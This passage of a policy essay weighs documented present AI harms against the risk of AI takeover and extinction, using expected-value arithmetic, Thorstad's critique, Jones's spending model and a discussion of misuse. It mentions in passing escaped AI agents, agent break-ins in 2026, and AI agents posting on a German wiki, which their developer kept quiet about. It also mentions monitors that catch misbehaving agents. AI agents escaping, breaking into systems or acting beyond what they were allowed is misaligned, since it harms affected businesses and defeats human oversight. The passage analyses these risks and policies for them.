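### Comparison with the evidence on takeover

The Dutch parents and the women in Grok's images can testify about what happened to them. Investigators can often trace the causes to details such as an indicator in a risk model or the feature that let users edit strangers' photographs. People who fear an AI takeover have to infer the risk from theory, laboratory tests and break-ins that caused limited damage.

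People can also test remedies. If X blocks a kind of image, outsiders can try to produce it and count how often they succeed. An employer can delete names and demographic labels from applications and repeat an audit the same afternoon. Some remedies fail, but people can see the failure in time to try another. Nobody can test a safeguard against AI takeover this way, because a lack of failures doesn't show that the safeguard works if it has never faced a system able to defeat it.

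The evidence on present harms is much weaker when critics try to add the harms up. No common unit covers a forged nude photograph, a lost career and a stolen pension, and the same case may be counted more than once because it can appear in an FBI complaint, a lawsuit and two databases. The best-measured harms are also not necessarily the worst. Fraud has precise figures because police can count the dollars lost, but there are no precise figures for the effect of chatbots on suicide, which could matter far more.

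Most of the figures also lack a comparison with what people would have done without AI. Human recruiters discriminate too, officials ruined Dutch families before they had a risk model, and fraud is much older than AI. Self-driving cars show how much the comparison can matter. According to Waymo's own figures, its robotaxis have far fewer crashes with serious injuries per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Someone who saw only the list of incidents could think the cars were dangerous, because the 148 incidents added in the summer of 2026 include at least six that involve them. In one, a robotaxi drove into a flooded road, and in another, one obstructed an ambulance. Waymo has an obvious interest in its result, but its figures include a comparison with human drivers, which a list of incidents cannot provide.

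## How to weigh present harms against catastrophic risk

A person can accept every documented present harm and still want governments to put preventing extinction first, because extinction would kill everyone. The usual argument for this is based on expected value, which here is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. With a world population of about 8 billion, a 10 per cent chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance means 800,000. Nobody has established a death toll for today's AI systems that comes near even the lower figure.

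A government cannot decide what to fund from these totals, because no programme would remove the whole danger. Suppose one programme is sure to save 10,000 lives. A programme against extinction would save as many on average if it cut the chance of extinction by 1.25 in a million (10,000 divided by the world population of 8 billion).

The smaller the danger is to begin with, the harder that is. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, the programme has to reduce it by one part in 80,000, which a single good research project might do. At 0.01 per cent, the programme has to reduce it by one part in 80, which would be a major achievement. Experts' estimates are too unreliable to show which figure is closer to the truth.

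### Knowing what a programme achieves

Saving 10,000 lives now is a realistic alternative to reducing catastrophic risk. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2023), cites the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimate that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that rate, saving 10,000 lives would cost $50 million. Health researchers can check such estimates by giving nets to some villages before others and comparing the number of deaths.

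Nobody can run such a trial for extinction. If the starting risk were 10 per cent, a trial would need roughly 900 billion Earths in each of its two groups to have a good chance of detecting a cut of 1.25 in a million. People who fund research on AI safety have to multiply guesses instead. Say that a project has a 10 per cent chance of producing a useful method, that laboratories have a 10 per cent chance of adopting it in time, that it then has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a disaster, and that a disaster is 10 per cent likely without it. The project cuts the risk by 10 in a million, eight times the 1.25 in a million it needs to match the bed nets. If each of the first three guesses is three times too high, the cut is only 0.37 in a million, and the bed nets are clearly the better choice.

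A project could also raise the risk, as Bostrom's warning about superintelligence may have done by helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI. If a project is 60 per cent likely to lower the risk by 1.25 in a million and 40 per cent likely to raise it by the same amount, its expected benefit falls from 10,000 lives to 2,000.

An effect may be real even if nobody can measure it. Governments pay for embassies without testing how many wars they prevent. But a funder who can't measure the final result has good reason to prefer projects with intermediate results that somebody can check. For example, researchers can count how often a monitoring system catches a misbehaving agent, even if they can't convert that count into a probability of extinction.

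### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Critics object that expected-value reasoning can justify anything if the stakes are large enough. Philosophers illustrate this with "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed man asks a passer-by for her wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. However unlikely she thinks he is to keep his promise, he can name a fortune so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

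How far this applies to AI depends on whose lives count. If only living people count, at most 8 billion lives are at stake, and a one-in-a-trillion cut in the chance of extinction would save less than a hundredth of a life on average. Longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority, also count people who may be born later. Bostrom has used 10¹⁶ future lives, or 10 million billion, as a conservative figure. The same cut would then save 10,000 lives on average, as many as the $50 million of bed nets. However, no evidence could ever show that a project had reduced the risk by that amount.

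Huw Price, one of the philosophers who answered *Nature*'s editorial in 2023, replies in *Big bang, low bar* that the objection isn't really relevant to AI, because experts give probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny. He is right about the danger as a whole, but a funder has to decide about individual projects, and one project's effect on that danger may still be tiny.

*Probing the Improbable* (2008) gives a reason to distrust any very small probability: a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose a scientist calculates that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that her reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a 1 per cent chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, and her calculation hardly affects it. A sceptic therefore cannot dismiss the danger from AI with a tiny probability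 that depends on a single argument. The same problem makes it hard to believe a campaigner who claims that a project has cut the risk by one in a trillion, since the campaigner's reasoning is far more likely than that to contain a mistake.

### Thorstad on the arithmetic

Thorstad criticises calculations that count future people. Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives, assuming that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. But those people will live only if humanity lasts another billion years. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to bring the risk in each century below about two in a million. Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15 to 20 per cent. A tiny cut in the total risk therefore requires an enormous cut in the risk in every century to come, and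 people alive today can do little about most of those centuries.

Such calculations also tend to leave out other dangers, such as nuclear war, that could wipe out humanity even if it survived AI. If the chance of extinction were 20 per cent in every century, humanity could expect to complete only about four more, so preventing a disaster now would give it a few more centuries rather than a billion years. A campaigner who stresses how many things could wipe us out therefore weakens the case for preventing any one of them.

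Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed that the money would reduce the biological danger by 1 per cent, and used three methods to estimate how often such catastrophes happen. Thorstad applied both corrections to their estimate by recalculating the cost on the assumption that other dangers exist and that the spending lowers the risk only in this century.

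| Method | Original cost per year of life | Corrected, total risk 20% a century | Corrected, total risk 1% a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.125–5 | $250–1,000 | $13–50 |
| 2 | $31–1,600 | $60,000–3.1 million | $3,000–150,000 |
| 3 | $18–50 | $35,000–100,000 | $1,800–5,000 |

The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. After the corrections, protection against biological disaster costs less than that per year of life saved only if the first method is used and the total risk is low.

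Thorstad's remaining objection is that the future may hold far fewer people than longtermists assume. For decades, women in most developed countries have had too few children to keep the population stable, and the same is happening elsewhere. He cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if present trends continue. Bostrom's conservative figure is at least 300,000 times as large.

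Longtermists can answer that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. That drop would restore most of the value of surviving this century, but Thorstad sees reasons to doubt it will happen. Others can appeal to even larger futures, such as the estimate of 10⁵² future lives mentioned in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. That many lives would outweigh everyone alive today even at odds of one in 10⁴⁰, but an argument that depends on such odds is again open to the mugging objection.

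None of these corrections affects the calculation that counts only the 8 billion people alive now. Thorstad has a strong case against the claim that preventing extinction is worth millions of times more than anything else, but he leaves open whether it is a good use of the next $50 million. He also points out that if experts overlooked three important factors, they have probably overlooked others, so nobody should be confident about what prevention is worth.

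### Duties to known victims

Some critics object to setting priorities by arithmetic at all. In a short article, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues write that "ethics is about more than doing the math". Their paper *AI and the falling sky* (2024) argues that a fair society pays special attention to people it has already disadvantaged. They fear that longtermism could justify sacrificing the rights of living people to prevent a predicted extinction, and they hold that extinction does not wrong the people who never exist because of it.

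Their objection is strongest when someone has already done wrong. The Dutch state owes compensation to the parents it falsely treated as fraudsters, and it can't cancel the debt on the grounds that the money would save more lives in Malawi. Many duties to victims can also be met without taking resources from work to prevent catastrophe. When X restricted the feature that let users undress women in photographs, it took no money or staff from research on AI takeover.

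The objection is less convincing when a government divides a budget for preventing future harm. Next year's victims of deepfake pornography are as unknown today as the victims of a later disaster. Extinction within the next few decades would also kill people who already exist, including poor people, so the point about people who never exist doesn't apply to those deaths. Jecker and colleagues appeal to *ubuntu*, an African ethic that allows people to put their own community first. Someone who accepts this ethic still has reason to fear a disaster that would kill their community.

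Critics who do want to count lives must compare AI's present harms with malaria as well as with extinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) observes that doubts about an AI takeover make work on poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. But money spent auditing recruitment software would almost certainly not save more lives than money spent on bed nets, and doubts about a takeover don't change that. The case for such audits depends on fairness and on who caused the harm, so Jecker and colleagues are right to make it in those terms.

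Some critics of AI existential-risk scenarios recommend considering the danger from AI alongside nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections. They do not want anyone to ignore extinction, but they think it inconsistent to halt AI because of its existential risk while doing little about the other dangers. That is fair, although a government that has neglected nuclear weapons could become consistent by doing more about them instead of less about AI risk.

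### How other fields treat unlikely disasters

Price argues that the worse a danger is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve attention, and he points to fields that already follow this principle. Emergency doctors test many people with chest pain who turn out to be well, because missing a heart attack is worse than running an unnecessary test. Courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

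His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before its launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied its booster rockets, warned that cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management had said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the agency's engineers thought the risk was nearer 1 in 100.

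Price suggests comparing AI with commercial aviation, where about three serious accidents a year on 100,000 flights a day come to roughly one in 10 million flights. He would treat this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. However, the aviation rate is per flight, and AI has no clear equivalent unit. A limit of one in 10 million per year would be a different standard from one in 10 million per new model. Price also acknowledges that the Thiokol engineers had designed the part whose failure they predicted, whereas nobody has yet built the AI system that people fear.

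Emergency room doctors test everyone with chest pain because the test is quick and cheap, but they don't perform heart surgery on everyone. By the same reasoning, even a small chance of disaster justifies investigating AI and paying for inexpensive precautions. Drastic measures need stronger evidence, particularly when a false alarm would harm people other than those who raised it.

### What prevention is worth

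Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, avoids the dispute about future generations by giving them no weight. He uses the value that American agencies place on a life when they write safety rules, about $10 million. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person. He also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of its GDP during the pandemic in response to a disease with a mortality of about 0.3 per cent, though he concedes that this may not have been the right amount.

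His rule for the share of GDP to spend, *s*, is

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and he cautiously guesses that it is 0.01. He puts the risk at 1 per cent. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01, 1 per cent and 180 gives 0.018, so the country should spend about 1.8 per cent of GDP on reducing the risk.

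His full model gives a much higher answer, 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. It depends on these assumptions:

- The chance of extinction over the decade is 1 per cent if nobody does anything about it.
- Spending can remove at most half of that risk.
- Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

His formulas imply that all this money would lower the chance of extinction from 1 per cent to about 0.67 per cent. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other values. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of GDP, but in about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did not work.

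Jones makes a strong case that a rich country should be willing to give up some ordinary consumption to reduce a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but his assumptions do not show that the money should come from other ways of saving lives. Under his assumptions, with American GDP at about $31 trillion, the first $50 million would lower the risk by roughly 6 in a billion. That is about 45 expected lives worldwide, at just over $1 million each. This is far less than American regulators consider worth spending to save a life, but the same sum could save 10,000 lives through bed nets. Safety research would have to be more than 200 times as effective as Jones assumes to save as many. The first projects in a small and neglected field might be that good, but any estimate of their effectiveness, including his, is a guess.

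*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similar conclusion to his by a different method. It finds that even at the lowest risk in the experts' range, society should be willing to give up at least 10 per cent of its consumption each year to avoid disaster. But that calculation assumes the payment would remove the danger completely, which nobody can guarantee.

### Disaster through human misuse

People could use AI to cause a catastrophe even if the system never escaped or became self-aware. It would only have to be good at following instructions. Much of the argument about priorities overlooks this risk and treats the choice as one between biased software today and a rogue superintelligence later. Jones imagines a data centre full of AI systems with the skills of Nobel-calibre biochemists, which invent a virus ten times as deadly and infectious as smallpox. In Gilson's article, he asks whether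 anyone could prevent disaster if all 8 billion people had access to a red button. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, about eight would press it that year.

Making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as information. A randomised trial published in 2026 tested whether chatbots help beginners acquire that skill. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. Some could use language models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the other group.

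This is the best direct evidence that chatbots had not made such work easy for amateurs, but it has serious limits. The percentages represent about four people in one group and five in the other, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the chance of success to almost a tripling. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, which could be luck. The models dated from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them. A trial with beginners also provides little evidence about how much models would help a trained biologist with one difficult step.

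Misuse is easier to guard against than takeover in one respect, because people can test some of the defences now. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order for sequences from dangerous viruses, and inspectors can test this screening by sending disguised orders and counting how many get through. The screening works equally well whether or not an AI system helped the customer.

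### How smaller harms could add up

Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk connects present harms with disaster more directly. In her account, smaller harms such as disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks and lost jobs could build up until a shock, which may have nothing to do with AI, brings society down. She contrasts this with decisive risk, a sudden event such as a takeover.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a severe shock this century is 20 per cent and the chance of never recovering from it is one in 1,000. The existential risk is then 0.02 per cent. If AI's smaller harms raise the chance of never recovering to one in 100, the risk rises to 0.2 per cent. A programme certain to save 10,000 lives is equivalent to cutting existential risk by 1.25 in a million. The increase here is more than a thousand times larger, so repairing even a small part of the damage could be worth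 a great deal. But this result depends on how much disinformation or surveillance affects a society's ability to recover, which nobody has measured.

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) describe ways the damage might happen without human-level general AI. By "risk factor" they mean something that makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond, without being a catastrophe itself. A race between the United States and China to lead in AI could be one, if it made their governments less willing to cooperate on other dangers. The power of technology companies over elected governments could be another. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted what Australian news outlets could do on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. AI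 could also help societies deal with a crisis, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not try to work out whether it does more harm than good overall.

The weak point is the step from a damaged society to one that can never recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people, and from two world wars. Anyone who predicts a permanent collapse needs to explain why the next shock would be different. The idea also supports dealing with some present harms more than others. Attacks on hospitals and power grids plainly make a society less able to withstand a shock. Biased recruitment software may be as unjust as many of these harms, but it probably has little effect on a country's chances of survival.

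### Policies that serve both aims

Incident reporting is useful to both sides because both need to know what has gone wrong. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" to include a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A power cut caused by an AI agent and a benefits system that discriminates against foreign parents could both qualify. A duty to report can also reveal cases that companies would rather hide, such as the posts by OpenAI's agents on the German wiki, which OpenAI kept quiet about.

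Outside audits can also help with both present harms and catastrophic risk. METR needed the AI companies' approval to publish confidential information from its review of their agents. A law that gave auditors access and let them publish their findings would remove the need for that approval. It would help an auditor who suspects discrimination as much as one who suspects a rogue deployment, though the two would need different expertise.

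Liability makes a company pay for harm it could have prevented. The mother of Sewell Setzer obtained a settlement from Google and Character.AI after her son's death, and a business that loses records to an escaped AI agent could sue the developer on similar grounds. After an extinction, no court would exist to award damages. The threat of a lawsuit can still give a company reason to prevent smaller accidents, and the same precautions might prevent a larger one. Liability works poorly when victims never learn that AI harmed them, or when a company could not afford to pay for the damage.

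General resilience helps even if nobody can predict the cause of a disaster. Jecker and colleagues cite a standard formula in which risk is hazard multiplied by exposure and vulnerability, so halving the vulnerability halves the risk whatever the hazard. Estonia, for example, keeps copies of essential government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg. The copies would be equally useful after a flood, a Russian cyberattack or an intrusion by AI agents. They would not help a teenager whose classmates have shared a fake nude picture of her, and they might not help against a system that could outwit every defender. Still, a government unsure which danger is greater can get a lot of protection this way without deciding.

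### Policies that set the aims against each other

Restrictions on open weights would make it harder for a terrorist to remove a powerful model's safeguards and run it in private. But Hugging Face depended on an open model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack on its systems. Researchers who look for bias also benefit from models they can examine without a company's permission. People who care about present harms may disagree about the restrictions, because offenders can use open image generators to make child sexual abuse material on their own computers.

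Licensing can create a conflict between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe, depending on which systems need a licence. In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable AI systems. Such a licence might stop a company from releasing a model that could help people make weapons. But it would not apply to the simple risk model that the Dutch tax authority used, and its cost could protect the largest companies from competitors. A government could license systems by use as well as capability, but it would then need many more inspectors.

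A pause in developing more powerful systems would give researchers time to work on safety, but it could also delay medical advances. Jecker and colleagues mention two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers discovered with the help of AI in 2020 and 2023. If a six-month pause delayed treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, 50,000 people would die, and the pause would have to cut the chance of extinction by 6.25 in a million to offset those deaths. The delay would cause fewer deaths if specialised medical research could continue, but Jecker and colleagues doubt that anyone could always tell in advance which research is dangerous. A pause like the one that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 would also have left every existing system in use, including any facial-recognition software that leads to wrongful arrests.

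Present harms and catastrophic risk compete most directly for research money, because a grant spent on one cannot be spent on the other. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that researchers and policymakers devote most of their limited time to the more urgent harms, while research on misaligned systems continues on a smaller scale. This recommendation rested partly on the view that dangerous systems were still far off and left plenty of time, which became harder to believe after the agent break-ins of 2026.

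Even someone who accepts that recommendation has to ask what the next grant would add, which depends on how much others already spend. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. A funder could therefore double safety work by moving a few per cent of the field's effort, nearly all of which could come from research that makes AI systems more capable rather than from research on discrimination or fraud.
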